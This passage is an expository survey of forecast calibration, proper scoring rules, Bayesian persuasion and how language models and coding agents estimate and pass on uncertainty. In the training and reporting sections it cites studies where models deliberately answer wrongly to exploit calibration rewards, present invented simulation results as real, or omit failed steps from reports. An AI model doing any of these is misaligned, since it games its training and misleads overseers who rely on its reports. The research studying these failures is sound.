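A user who best-responds to reports also defines a scoring rule, in which a report's score is the user's resulting loss. For the prescriber, a report of up to 10% leads to a loss of 100 if the patient is allergic and 0 otherwise, while a higher report leads to a loss of 10 either way. An honest report gives the prescriber the lowest expected loss, so this rule is proper. Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues prove in *U-Calibration* (2023) that the same holds for every best-responding user, and Hu and Wu show that every proper scoring rule is the payoff of some decision. Choosing a proper scoring rule therefore means choosing which user's loss to measure.

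A forecaster can score well under one rule and still leave some users worse off than if they had ignored the forecasts. In an example by Kleinberg and colleagues, an event happens half the time, and a forecaster always reports either 0% or 100% and is right in 80% of cases. The forecaster's Brier score is 0.20, which beats the 0.25 for always reporting 50%. Each round, a user can bet on the event, which wins 0.9 if right and loses 0.1 if wrong, or against it, which wins 0.1 if right and loses 0.9 if wrong. Someone who ignores the forecasts and always bets on the event wins 0.4 per round on average. Someone who trusts them wins only 0.3, because each wrong forecast of 0% loses 0.9. The paper proves that this can happen under every bounded proper scoring rule.

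### Calibrated reports and swap regret

*Regret* is what a user could have saved by acting differently, judged in hindsight. *External regret* compares the user's actions with the best single action for all cases. *Swap regret* allows a finer revision, in which the user may replace each action with another according to a fixed rule, such as "wherever I gave the drug, give the substitute":

swap regret = average loss of the actions taken − lowest average loss after replacing each action by a fixed rule

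Foster and Vohra's work in the late 1990s linked swap regret to calibration. Reports are perfectly calibrated if and only if no user who best-responds to them has swap regret, whatever the user's losses. Kleinberg and colleagues prove both directions in a form that also covers small errors.

Calibration rules out swap regret. Among the patients who received the drug, some had a report of 1% and others perhaps 3% or 7%, but the drug had the lowest expected loss at each of those probabilities. If the reports are calibrated, 7% of the patients with a report of 7% are allergic, so the drug also had the lowest actual average loss in that group. The same is true of every other group that received the drug. Replacing the drug with the substitute would therefore not reduce the loss in any group, or overall. The same argument applies to any other action.

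*Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) proves that when reported probabilities are calibrated, no rule for turning them into actions does better than choosing the action that would be best if the reported probability were correct.

For the other direction, suppose the reports are miscalibrated. The proof constructs a user who loses by trusting them. The user names a number a between 0 and 1 and incurs a loss of (a − x)², where x is the outcome. This loss is the Brier score, which is strictly proper, so a user who trusts a report of p names p. In hindsight, the best replacement for p is f, the true frequency among the cases with that report, which lowers the average loss on those cases by (p − f)². Averaged over all cases, this reduction equals the calibration error in the Brier score, which is positive whenever some report differs from its group's frequency.

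The theorem guarantees only that if the reports are miscalibrated, at least one user will have swap regret. The prescriber who trusts the 5% reports has none, because they gave everyone the drug and the only possible swap, giving everyone the substitute, would raise the loss from 4.9 to 10.

A prescriber with one more option does have swap regret. Suppose the prescriber can also give the drug under observation, with a loss of 2 if the patient is not allergic and 30 if they are. At a reported allergy probability of 5%, observation has the lowest expected loss, 3.4. At the true probability of 40%, observation has an expected loss of 13.2, compared with 10 for the substitute. Replacing "observe" with "substitute" would therefore reduce the expected loss by 3.2 for each of the 100 high-risk patients, or 0.32 per patient overall.

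The theorem holds on average, and Zhao and colleagues caution that it gives no guarantee for an individual decision. It also applies only to users who act on the report alone. A prescriber who also knows the patient's age could find that the reports are too low for children and too high for adults. Ruling this out requires *multicalibration*, which is calibration within each of many overlapping groups.

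### Standards that are easier to meet or to check

No real model is perfectly calibrated, and it is hard to check how close a model comes when there are many possible states. For example, a model that identifies skin diseases reports a probability for each disease, and few patients get exactly the same set of probabilities. Zhao and colleagues note that the data needed for full calibration can grow exponentially with the number of diseases.

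They propose *decision calibration*, which covers a stated set of users instead of all conceivable ones. For every combination of a loss function and a best-response rule from that set, the average loss calculated from the reports must equal the average loss actually suffered. This guarantees that none of these users could do better by switching to another user's rule, and that each knows in advance how much loss to expect. The prescriber who expects 1.4 and suffers 4.9 lacks the second guarantee.

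If the set contains all users who choose among at most a fixed number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diseases. Recalibrating neural networks to this standard led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods in tests on images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

The approach also shows that some common checks cover only a narrow range of decisions. *Confidence calibration* requires only that the probability given to the most likely answer match how often that answer is right. Zhao and colleagues prove that this is equivalent to decision calibration for users who either accept the answer or decline it, with one fixed loss for declining and another for every wrong answer. This doesn't cover the prescriber, for whom missing an allergy is far worse than a false alarm.

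Kleinberg and colleagues introduced *U-calibration*, which covers every user with bounded losses but guarantees each of them less. Its error is the most that any such user could have reduced their loss by ignoring the reports and acting on the base rate. If the error is zero, no such user does worse by trusting the reports than by acting on the base rate alone.

Reporting 5% in place of 40% fully meets this standard, since no user does worse with those reports than with the base rate of 4.9% for everyone. Reporting 1% does not meet it, because a prescriber whose substitute has a loss of 3 would trust the report, give everyone the drug and lose 4.9, whereas acting on the base rate would lose only 3.0.

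Kleinberg and colleagues consider full calibration most worthwhile when someone with a stake in the user's action controls the event, as in a game. For events like the weather, they find it "not obvious" what full calibration adds. The allergy example suggests that it can add a good deal even when nobody controls the event, as patients don't choose to be allergic. The original prescriber loses 4.9 by trusting perfectly U-calibrated reports, but would lose only 1.9 with calibrated versions of the same reports.

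Hu and Wu's *Calibration Decision Loss*, or CDL, measures that difference. A user's saving is the average reduction in loss if every report were changed to the true frequency in its group, and the CDL is the largest saving for any user whose losses lie between 0 and 1. It is zero only if the reports are perfectly calibrated, and a small value limits how much any such user can lose through miscalibration. The original prescriber's saving is 3.0 with reports of 5% and zero with reports of 1%, because changing 1% to 4.9% alters no prescription. The CDL measures the harm from trusting a report and does not count information that the report leaves out.

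The most common measure of miscalibration, *expected calibration error* (ECE), is the average absolute gap between the reported probability of an event and how often it happens. Hu and Wu show that the CDL is at most twice the ECE and often much smaller. In one of their examples, events reported at 40% and 60% actually happen 20% and 80% of the time. The ECE is 0.2, but a user with a 50% threshold loses nothing, because each report is on the same side of the threshold as the actual frequency.

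Perfect calibration and zero swap regret are equivalent, but forecasters who learn as they go can approach them at different rates. Roth and Shi (2024), in *Forecasting for Swap Regret for All Downstream Agents*, showed that forecasts can drive every user's swap regret towards zero faster than any method can drive down the ECE against an adversary. For yes-or-no events, Hu and Wu proved a stronger bound that does not depend on how many actions a user has.

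Nobody can estimate the CDL reliably from a sample. Bairaktari, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret*, give the example of a perfectly calibrated forecaster whose reports are spread evenly between 1/3 and 2/3. In any sample, each report occurs only once. A decision maker with hindsight can then replace each report with its own outcome, so the measured CDL is at least 1/9, however large the sample.

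Their solution is for the user to round the report at random to a neighbouring point on a grid before best-responding, with probabilities that keep the average the same. On a grid of quarters, 40% becomes 25% two times in five and 50% three times in five. Many cases then share a report, so their frequencies can be estimated. The new measure, *Soft-Binned Calibration Decision Loss*, sets the grid by balancing the error from rounding against the measured miscalibration. If its value is α, every user with losses between 0 and 1 who rounds in this way has swap regret of at most 4α. Apart from logarithmic factors, the error in estimating the measure shrinks with the square root of the number of cases, which is close to the best possible rate.

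This is the most usable of the general guarantees, but it can be loose when the worst outcome is rare and severe. On the prescriber's scale, where the largest loss is 100, even an α of 0.01 allows a swap regret of 4 per patient, which is more than the 3.0 per patient that the accurate report is worth. A team that knows its prescriber's losses will learn more from calculating how much miscalibration adds to them.

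### A sender with aims of its own

Suppose the company that runs the allergy model also sells the substitute and wants as many patients as possible to get it. If nobody checks the model's reports, the company can have it report 40% for everyone. A trusting prescriber then gives everyone the substitute and loses 10 per patient.

Calibration rules this out, because the average of calibrated reports must equal the base rate of 4.9%. But the company can still give the same report to the 100 high-risk patients and 333 of the low-risk patients. About 43 of these 433 patients are allergic, so a report of just over 10% is calibrated and just high enough for the prescriber to choose the substitute. The other 567 patients get a report of 1%, which is their true risk.

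The prescriber's loss is now 433 × 10 + 567 × 1 = 4,897, or 4.9 per patient, the same as with no report. Calibration keeps the loss from going any higher, but the company gets all the benefit of the information. Recalibrating wouldn't help, since the reports already match the frequencies. A company that sold the drug instead could get its way even more easily, by reporting 4.9% for everyone, and everyone would get the drug.

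Economists call this kind of problem *Bayesian persuasion*. A sender commits in advance to a rule for what to reveal, and a receiver who knows the rule updates by Bayes' theorem. Tang, Fang and colleagues (2025) prove in *Persuasive Prediction via Decision Calibration* that any pattern of beliefs a sender could induce is also the pattern of reports of some perfectly calibrated predictor, and vice versa. Calibration therefore leaves the sender free to choose how much to reveal, and to whom.

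Tang and colleagues also show how a sender can use past data to learn a predictor of this kind that is nearly optimal within a given class, while keeping the receivers' swap regret low. Their example senders are fairly benign, such as a power company whose forecasts of strain on the grid encourage customers to save electricity, but the seller of the substitute could use the same method.

Feng and Tang (2025), in *Persuasive Calibration*, study what happens if the receiver tolerates a small calibration error. With an ECE of up to 0.01 allowed, the company in the allergy example could add 444 low-risk patients to the high-risk group instead of 333. It would then sell the substitute to 544 patients, and the prescriber's loss would rise to 5.9, which is higher than with no report.

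Feng and Tang find that a sender who cares only about the receiver's action does best by using the tolerance to make high reports too high and low reports too low, while keeping middle reports accurate. But more tolerance can help the receiver. They construct a case in which the receiver does better with a slightly miscalibrated sender than with a perfectly calibrated one, because the extra freedom leads the sender to reveal more.

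A receiver who wants protection from selective reporting has to check resolution as well as calibration. Resolution is harder to judge, because a low value may only mean that the records contain little information. Comparing the reports with those of another model that reads the same records would help show whether that is the reason. Paying the company according to its Brier score would also discourage it from mixing the groups, which worsens the score from 0.0329 to 0.0446, but only if the company would lose more in payment than it would profit from the extra substitutes.

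## What language models can report about their own uncertainty

The allergy model in the earlier examples reported a probability, such as 1% or 40%. A language model produces text, but a developer can get a probability from it in several ways. These methods differ in how much computation they need, and they can give different numbers for the same patient because they estimate probabilities of different things.

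### Token probabilities and wordings

A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in an answer gives the probability that the model would write exactly that answer. This takes almost no extra computation, because the model computes the token probabilities anyway. Providers of closed models often hide these probabilities, but Wagner and Abend (2025) note in *Express Your Doubts* that users can approximate them by sampling many answers.

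Suppose a prescriber asks a language model whether a patient is allergic, and the model would write these answers with these invented probabilities:

| Answer | Probability | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "Yes, allergic." | 35% | allergic |
| "No." | 25% | not allergic |
| "Not allergic." | 20% | not allergic |
| "No allergy recorded." | 15% | not allergic |
| "The patient is allergic." | 5% | allergic |

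The most likely wording is "Yes, allergic", but the wordings that mean "not allergic" have 60% of the probability in total. The entropy is 2.1 bits over the five wordings and 0.97 bits over the two meanings. If all five wordings had meant "not allergic", the entropy over wordings would still be 2.1 bits, even though the model would have no uncertainty about the answer.

*Semantic entropy*, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, is the entropy over the meanings of a model's answers. A developer samples several answers to the same question, uses a language model to group the answers that imply each other, adds up the probability in each group and computes the entropy of the totals. This requires generating several full answers per question and comparing them in pairs, of which ten answers make 45.

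A simpler signal is agreement, the share of samples that give the same answer. In *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026) avoid pairwise comparisons by converting each response to the form the task needs, such as a label, a number or a set of labels. For a question with one right answer, the best choice is the most common label, and the uncertainty is the share of samples that differ from it. If six of ten samples mean "not allergic", the uncertainty is 40%.

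Tomov and colleagues prove that this figure is a lower bound on the model's error. In the example, 40% of the samples are wrong if the patient is not allergic and 60% are wrong if they are, so at least 40% are wrong either way. A low figure doesn't show that the error is low, because ten identical answers have an uncertainty of zero and can all be wrong.

### What a model writes and what is true

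Even a perfect measure of what a model would answer is not the probability of an allergy. Wagner and Abend attribute this difference to how developers train these models. In the first stage, a model learns to imitate text, so its probabilities reflect how often people write something. For example, models are biased towards describing bananas as green, probably because writers seldom mention that a banana is yellow.

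Later training rewards good answers, which changes what the model's probabilities mean. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the most accurate prediction is "heads" on every toss, so an ideal predictor would give "heads" a probability of 100%. Likewise, it would write "not allergic" every time for a patient with a 40% risk of allergy. Its samples would all agree and its semantic entropy would be zero, but the patient's risk would still be 40%. Wagner and Abend therefore recommend having the model write the probability in its answer.

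The chance that a task succeeds is yet another quantity. *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) contrasts knowing the capital of France with being able to fix a bug through a series of file edits, commands and test runs. Whether the fix succeeds depends on steps the agent has not yet taken and on tests it may never see, so even if ten sampled fixes agree, they can all fail the same hidden test.

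### Stated confidence, probes and prediction sets

Asking a model to state its confidence takes a few extra tokens, or a few hundred if the model first writes out reasons it might be wrong. The number refers directly to the event, but a set of such numbers can be inconsistent. If a model gives 60% to one outcome and 50% to the only alternative, someone could sell it a $1 bet on each for $0.60 and $0.50, collecting $1.10 and paying out $1 whichever outcome occurs. Philosophers call such a sure loss a *Dutch book*.

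In *From Prompts to Posteriors*, Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026) looked for Dutch books in three models' answers to related forecasting questions. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, the answers violated the probability rule being tested in more than half of cases for almost every combination of model and rule. When they asked the questions in a single conversation, the rate fell to 10% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and to one case in 30 for Gemma 4 31B. The probabilities a model reports may therefore be inconsistent with each other if a pipeline sends it related questions in separate calls.

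A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its output. To build one, a developer collects the model's answers, marks each as right or wrong, and fits a formula that predicts the marks from the activations. The probe then estimates the chance that an answer is right, for questions like those used to build it. Running a probe takes little compute, but building one requires marked answers and access to the model's internals.

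*Conformal prediction* turns any of these scores into a set of possible answers that contains the right one at a guaranteed minimum rate. Suppose a developer has 99 questions with known answers and wants the set to contain the right answer at least 90% of the time. The developer records the probability the model gave to the right answer on each question, sorts these from highest to lowest, and uses the 90th as a cutoff. If the cutoff is 7%, the set for a new question contains every answer with a probability of at least 7%. The guarantee holds even if the model's probabilities are poor, though the sets then tend to be large. It requires new questions to come from the same source as the old ones.

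The 90% is an average over all questions, so coverage can be much lower for one group of patients. A set also omits how likely each answer is, which the prescriber needs to know. If one patient has an 8% risk of allergy and another has a 40% risk, a cut-off of 7% produces the same set for both, "allergic or not allergic", but the first should get the drug and the second the substitute.

*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compared several confidence signals for one model, Qwen2.5-7B, after ordinary training to reason. The model answered HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from several paragraphs, but the researchers had removed some of those paragraphs. The ranking score in the table is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer got a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The last two columns are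 averages over six other question sets.

| Signal | Ranking score, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | Ranking score, other sets | ECE, other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Average token probability of the answer | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.42 |
| Linear probe | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.38 |
| Second model trained to judge answers | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.24 |

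The model was right on 63% of the HotpotQA questions. Its stated confidence was about as useful as stating 100% every time, which would have given an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.37 and a ranking score of 0.50. The token probabilities were also far too high. Damani and colleagues explain that the model usually reaches an answer while reasoning, so each token is almost certain by the time it writes the answer down.

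The probe was better calibrated, but the token probabilities ranked the answers best on HotpotQA. A receiver who can recalibrate the reports should therefore prefer the token probabilities on familiar questions. *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a survey, describes a similar conflict in which signals that match a model's average accuracy are often poor at separating right from wrong attempts at a single question.

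### Do language models update as Bayesians?

A stage that receives evidence bit by bit has to revise its probabilities using Bayes' rule. The rule implies the *martingale property*, which means that a forecaster's current probability must equal the average probability they expect to hold later. A forecaster who expects new evidence to raise their estimate on average should therefore have raised it already.

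In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) used this property to test the popular idea that language models learn from examples in a prompt by implicit Bayesian inference. They describe a drug trial with results for 50 of 100 patients. A model could predict patient 51's result directly, or it could invent results for other patients first. The invented results contain no new information, so the prediction should stay the same on average.

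Falck and colleagues tested models from Llama 2 7B to GPT-4 on simulated coin flips, numbers drawn from a bell curve and a simple diagnosis task. On coin flips, most models passed when they generated half as many results as they had seen, but deviations became frequent when they generated twice as many. On the bell-curve data, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. They concluded that this kind of learning was not Bayesian.

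Later work found that the failure depends on the setting. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had two small models answer the same multiple-choice question many times in a row, with each model able to see its earlier answers. The models' answer probabilities drifted over roughly the first five answers and then settled. Starting the list with a few answers sampled separately from the same model removed most of the drift.

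However, consistency over time did not guarantee calibration. For Llama 3.1 8B, the settled probabilities with five starting answers had a lower expected calibration error than asking once on a general-knowledge test (0.13 against 0.25), but a higher one on a commonsense test (0.20 against 0.11). This fits the theory, because a forecaster who always reports 97% satisfies the martingale property whatever the outcome.

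Filbry and colleagues compared models' probabilities with the exact Bayesian posterior. In their simulated laboratory, a model had to identify one of eight invented protein classes by choosing among six experiments. The prompt contained the prior and all the formulas needed to calculate the likelihoods. Without written reasoning, the models' probabilities soon diverged from the exact posterior, and by the end they gave the true class at least 30 percentage points less probability than a Bayesian program did. With reasoning, recent models came close to the exact posterior, and Gemma 4 31B matched the program throughout.

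A harder version of the test used likelihoods that had no simple formula. Gemini 2.5 Pro did poorly on it by reasoning alone, but matched the Bayesian program once it could write and run Python code. The models in these tests are weaker than the best current ones, so failing to carry out Bayes' rule is no longer a good general objection to language models that can reason and use tools.

In most pipelines the model isn't given the likelihoods and has to judge how much each piece of evidence should count, and the results are less favourable. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) used a second model to extract beliefs from reasoning models' written reasoning as they searched for good experimental conditions. All the reasoning models overreacted to new data. *BayesBench* (2026) reports that larger models were better at inferring hidden facts from a conversation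 but could overreact to coin flips.

*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026), by contrast, found that models' updates matched Bayesian ones less and less well as repeated games went on, and warns that this may lead to underreaction. *Martingale Score* (2025) offers a way to detect either error without knowing the right answer, by testing whether a model's starting belief predicts the direction of its updates, which it wouldn't for a Bayesian. If high beliefs tend to rise further, the model is entrenched, and if they tend to fall back, it is overreacting. Pipeline builders would have to run such a test on their own task, since the published results don't support one correction for all tasks.

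Training can also teach a model to update its beliefs. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, studied two versions of Gemma 2 9B that recommend flights to a user with unknown preferences. One had learned from the flights users chose, and the other from a Bayesian program's recommendations, which are sometimes wrong because they are based on only a few choices. The second version agreed with the Bayesian program on 84% of recommendations, compared with 69% for the first.

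Probes found beliefs about the user's preferences in the middle layers of both versions. In the version trained on true choices, the recommendations did not use all the information in those beliefs. A model's internal state can therefore give the next stage better information than its answer does, if the developer can access that state.

### Agents that predict their own success

Kaddour and colleagues asked agents how likely they were to complete each of 100 programming tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a test in which an agent must change several files of a real software project. GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 each attempted the tasks. For each model, a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. It could read files and search the code, but could not run or change anything.

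The researchers collected estimates before the agent started work, after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps, and once the proposed fix was complete. In another version of the final review, they told the agent to look for bugs before giving its estimate. The table shows the average estimates as percentages.

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After looking for bugs |
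|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35 | 70 | 67 | 63 | 47 | 73 | 61 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22 | 99 | 87 | 80 | 67 | 77 | 62 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27 | 64 | 58 | 37 | 17 | 61 | 47 |

Gemini 3 Pro succeeded on 22% of the tasks, but its reviewers predicted a 77% success rate. Across all models and methods, 62% of the success estimates for failed tasks were at least 70%, while only 11% of those for successful tasks were below 30%.

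The estimates also did little to separate good fixes from bad ones. The ranking scores for the ordinary final review were 0.58 for GPT, 0.55 for Claude and 0.51 for Gemini. Recalibrating Gemini's reports would therefore give a receiver an estimate close to 22% for every task. That would prevent misplaced trust but would barely help the receiver choose which fixes to check.

For all three models, estimates made before the work ranked the tasks slightly better than the ordinary final review did, with scores of 0.62, 0.64 and 0.53. The differences are too small to be conclusive with 100 tasks. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking fix distracts the reviewer from the task's difficulty. In one case, an agent estimated a 45% chance of success beforehand because the fix required the exact name of a browser setting. After seeing a tidy patch, the reviewer estimated 82%, but the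 patch failed.

Confidence fell during the work in 71% of GPT's runs and 97% of Claude's, but by nearly the same amount whether the run succeeded or failed. At the 75% mark, Claude's average estimate was below its actual success rate. A rule that stopped an agent when its confidence dropped would therefore have stopped many runs that were going to succeed.

Looking for bugs improved the calibration of the estimates. The ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.30 for GPT, from 0.66 to 0.53 for Gemini and from 0.37 to 0.24 for Claude. In one case, a reviewer given an ordinary prompt estimated an 85% chance that a one-line addition was correct. The bug-hunting reviewer noticed that a later function would still drop the new field and estimated 25%. The fix was in fact wrong. Looking for bugs also raised the average cost of a review from $0.23 to $0.52.

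Part of this improvement comes from estimates falling on successful and failed tasks alike. GPT's estimates fell by 11 points on successful tasks and 12 on failed ones, so the search for bugs added no information about which fixes were good. Fitting a simple correction curve to GPT's ordinary estimates gave an ECE of 0.01, far better than the new prompt did. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed tasks and 5 on successful ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. This suggests that the prompt uncovered real problems for these two models, but neither difference was statistically significant.

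Asking several models was not a reliable safeguard either. In 87% of cases, all three models agreed before the work began on whether the task would succeed, but only 13% of those shared predictions were right. With the bug-hunting prompt, they agreed in 44% of cases and were right in 38% of those. A preference for their own work does not explain the overconfidence. On a subset of 25 tasks, GPT rated its own fixes higher than Gemini's, but Gemini also rated GPT's fixes higher than its own, and the ratings were overconfident for every combination of rater and author.

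The study covers only programming, and newer models have replaced all three agents, so its exact percentages may not carry over. A developer can still repeat the method on any set of tasks with known outcomes.

### Unclear question or missing knowledge?

A low probability is not enough to decide whether the next stage should search for information or ask the user. In *Beyond "I Don't Know"*, Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can also report why they are uncertain. Their test, UA-Bench, has more than 3,500 questions. For each one, a model must answer, state that the question is ambiguous or lacks necessary information, or state that it is clear but beyond the model's ability.

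The researchers knew in advance which questions had no definite answer. For each model, they identified gaps in ability by checking which answerable questions it failed. They then computed an *F1 score* out of 100 for each kind of uncertainty, which combines the share of cases a model caught with how often its label was right.

The 18 models were mostly better at spotting flawed questions than at admitting their own limits. On factual questions, Gemini 3 Flash scored 72.0 for spotting flawed questions and 29.0 for admitting its own limits, and the small Qwen3-8B scored 69.8 and 4.0. Claude Sonnet 4 did much better on mathematics, with 82.5 and 86.6, so a model can do both well there.

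Extended reasoning often lowered models' scores for recognizing their own limits. On mathematics, it raised the largest Qwen3 model's accuracy on answerable questions from 78.9% to 80.0%, but lowered its score for recognizing its limits from 84.8 to 0. Ren and colleagues suspect that training for strong reasoning leads a model to act as though it should find a solution, so when it fails, it tends to attribute the failure to the question. There were exceptions, such as the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, whose score rose on factual questions.

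In a pipeline, an agent with this bias would ask users to clarify requests that were already clear, when a search or a calculator would have helped. Even when the agent correctly labels a question as flawed, asking the user may not help, because UA-Bench also includes commonsense questions that nobody can answer.

Ren and colleagues also trained two small Qwen3 models on rewritten mathematics problems, rewarding them more for correctly admitting uncertainty than for giving a wrong answer. The models became better at identifying the source of their uncertainty, including on factual questions, without losing accuracy.

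### Training for calibrated confidence

The usual reward in training a model to reason is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a justified answer, and admitting ignorance earns nothing. Damani and colleagues had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted a Brier penalty:

reward = correct − (q − correct)², where "correct" is 1 or 0

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model reports confidence q, the expected reward is p² − (q − p)². For any given answer, this is highest when q = p, so the model does best by reporting the true probability. The expected reward is then p², which increases with p, so the model also has a reason to give the answer most likely to be right.

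The Brier penalty alone would favor a deliberately wrong answer over an honest but uncertain one. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, reporting 60% confidence has an expected penalty of 0.24, while giving a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence has no penalty. With the combined reward, the expected reward is 0.36 for the honest answer and 0 for the deliberate error.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, work out which rewards give a model no incentive to answer wrongly on purpose and report low confidence. Doubling the weight of the Brier penalty creates that incentive. The expected reward for an honest report becomes 2p² − p, where p is the chance that the answer is correct. This is negative when p is below 50%, so the model does better with a deliberate error at 0% confidence,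 which earns 0. Replacing the Brier penalty with the logarithm of the probability given to the outcome also fails, because an honest 60% answer earns about −0.07 on average, while a deliberate error with confidence close to 0% earns almost 0. In their experiments on practical question sets, models exploited unsafe rewards by answering some questions wrongly on purpose.

Tan and colleagues also construct safe rewards that penalise overconfidence more than underconfidence, or the reverse. In their experiments, models tended to err in the direction with the smaller penalty. This could suit a pipeline in which one kind of error does more damage, but the deliberate bias would make the model less useful to other users.

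Damani and colleagues' combined reward cut the ECE of stated confidence on HotpotQA from 0.37 to 0.03, while accuracy stayed about the same, at 62.1% against 63.0%. The ranking score rose from 0.50 to 0.69. Most of the drop in ECE came from the reward. Prompting the ordinary model to analyse its uncertainty lowered the ECE only to 0.34, while the model trained with the combined reward reached 0.09 without any written analysis. Writing the analysis lengthened that model's responses from 113 to 249 tokens.

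On the six question sets outside its training, the model's ECE was 0.21, less than half the 0.46 from ordinary training but still large enough to mislead a prescriber with a 10% threshold. The model also sometimes gave contradictory answers with high confidence when asked the same question repeatedly. A team that uses such a model for a new kind of task should measure its calibration again on that task.

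A successor, *RL-ARC* (2026), uses the confidence a model expresses during its reasoning as well as the number it gives at the end. Both methods reward the model for judging single answers, so they do not directly address the overconfidence that Kaddour and colleagues found in agents on long tasks.

### Obstacles that the report leaves out

A report can also mislead by omitting an obstacle. Suppose an agent searches hospital records and reports "no allergy found" without saying that some records would not open. A patient whose record showed no allergy has a 1% risk of being allergic. If the failures are unrelated to allergies, a patient whose record would not open has the overall risk of 4.9%. If giving the drug to an allergic patient has a loss of 100 and giving a substitute has a loss of 3, the prescriber should give the drug to the first patient and the substitute to the second. With the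 same report for both, the prescriber gives the second patient the drug too, at an expected loss of 4.9 instead of 3.

Recalibration can't separate the two groups. A model can also report work it never did. Filbry and colleagues found that, on the hard version of the protein task, models without access to code sometimes recognized the need for a simulation and then presented invented results from one. The next stage couldn't tell these from real results unless it also received a log of the programs that had run.

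Pipeline builders can guard against both failures by requiring every report to list the files the agent could not open and the steps it did not complete, then checking that list against the system's log.

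## How uncertainty is passed from one stage to the next

A stage that estimates its own uncertainty well still has to put that estimate into a form the next stage can use. It can pass on its single best output, a short list of its best outputs, a set of random samples, or the full distribution, which gives the probability of every possible output.

### Three readings of one entry

Suppose a patient's record contains a handwritten allergy entry. One program reads the name of the drug, and a second reports whether the patient is allergic to penicillins. The first program gives "amoxicillin" a probability of 0.4, "amlodipine" 0.3 and "amitriptyline" 0.3. Only amoxicillin is a penicillin.

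In a *greedy* chain, each stage passes on only its best output. The second program therefore receives "amoxicillin" and answers "yes", although "no" has a probability of 0.6. Each program gave the best answer it could from its input, but the chain still went wrong because it dropped two readings that both lead to "no".

To get the right probability, the second program has to work out the answer for every reading and weight it by the probability of that reading:

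P(answer) = sum over readings z of P(z) × P(answer | z)

For "yes", this gives 0.4 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.4. The formula assumes that the rest of the record does not affect the answer once the reading is known. If the record also showed treatment for high blood pressure, for which doctors prescribe amlodipine, the probabilities of the readings would have to change before the formula was applied.

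| What the first program passes on | What the second program receives | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Single best output | amoxicillin | yes |
| Two best, with weights | amoxicillin 0.4, amlodipine 0.3 | yes, at 57% |
| 25 samples | amoxicillin about 10 times, the others about 15 | no, about 85% of the time |
| Full distribution | all three readings with their probabilities | no, at 60% |

The list of two fails because it omits a reading that would have changed the answer. A list of three would work here, but no fixed length is always enough. If the 0.6 were spread over six readings at 0.1 each, the list would need six entries before "no" came out ahead.

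Samples are random draws from the distribution, so "amoxicillin" appears in about 40% of them. A majority vote over 25 draws can still be wrong by chance. With 101 draws, the vote is "no" about 98% of the time.

However, in the earlier examples, the second program should give the prescriber the 40% probability that the answer is "yes", rather than the majority vote. It can estimate this probability from the share of samples that give "yes". A prescriber who trusts the majority answer, "no", gives the drug, at an expected loss of 40, against 10 for the substitute. The greedy chain's "yes" would have led to the better treatment, but only by luck.

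### Sampling a whole pipeline

*Solving the Problem of Cascading Errors* (Finkel, Manning and Ng, 2006) tested sampling on pipelines that analyse text. Such pipelines are still common. *PASC* (2026) describes pipelines that find names in a text and link them to database entries as among the most widely deployed language systems.

One of their tasks was *semantic role labelling*, working out who did what to whom. In a sentence about a car maker that sold 1,214 cars, the maker is the agent and the cars are what it acted on. A program called a parser first works out the sentence's grammatical structure, then a second program assigns roles to the phrases the parser found. If the parser groups the words wrongly, there may be no phrase that matches a role, and the second program will almost certainly miss that role.

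The other task, *textual entailment*, was to decide whether one passage supports another. For example, a report that coffee may reduce the risk of some diseases supports the statement that coffee has health benefits. The first stage of this pipeline marked names, the second parsed the sentences and the third made this decision.

Finkel and her co-authors treated each pipeline as a *Bayesian network*, a set of variables in which each depends directly on only a few others. Every stage is a variable, and its possible values are all the outputs it could produce. The probability of one complete set of outputs is a product:

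P(all outputs) = product over stages of P(output of the stage | outputs it received)

Summing this over everything except the final output extends the earlier formula to any number of stages. The exact sum is infeasible to compute for most language tasks because the number of possible parses grows exponentially with sentence length. Some parsers can store all the parses in a compact form, but engineers then have to rebuild the later stages to read it.

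The sampling algorithm avoids the sum by running the stages many times and returning the most common final answer. In each run, every stage comes after the stages it depends on. Each stage draws one output at random, according to its probabilities given any outputs it received, and passes that output on.

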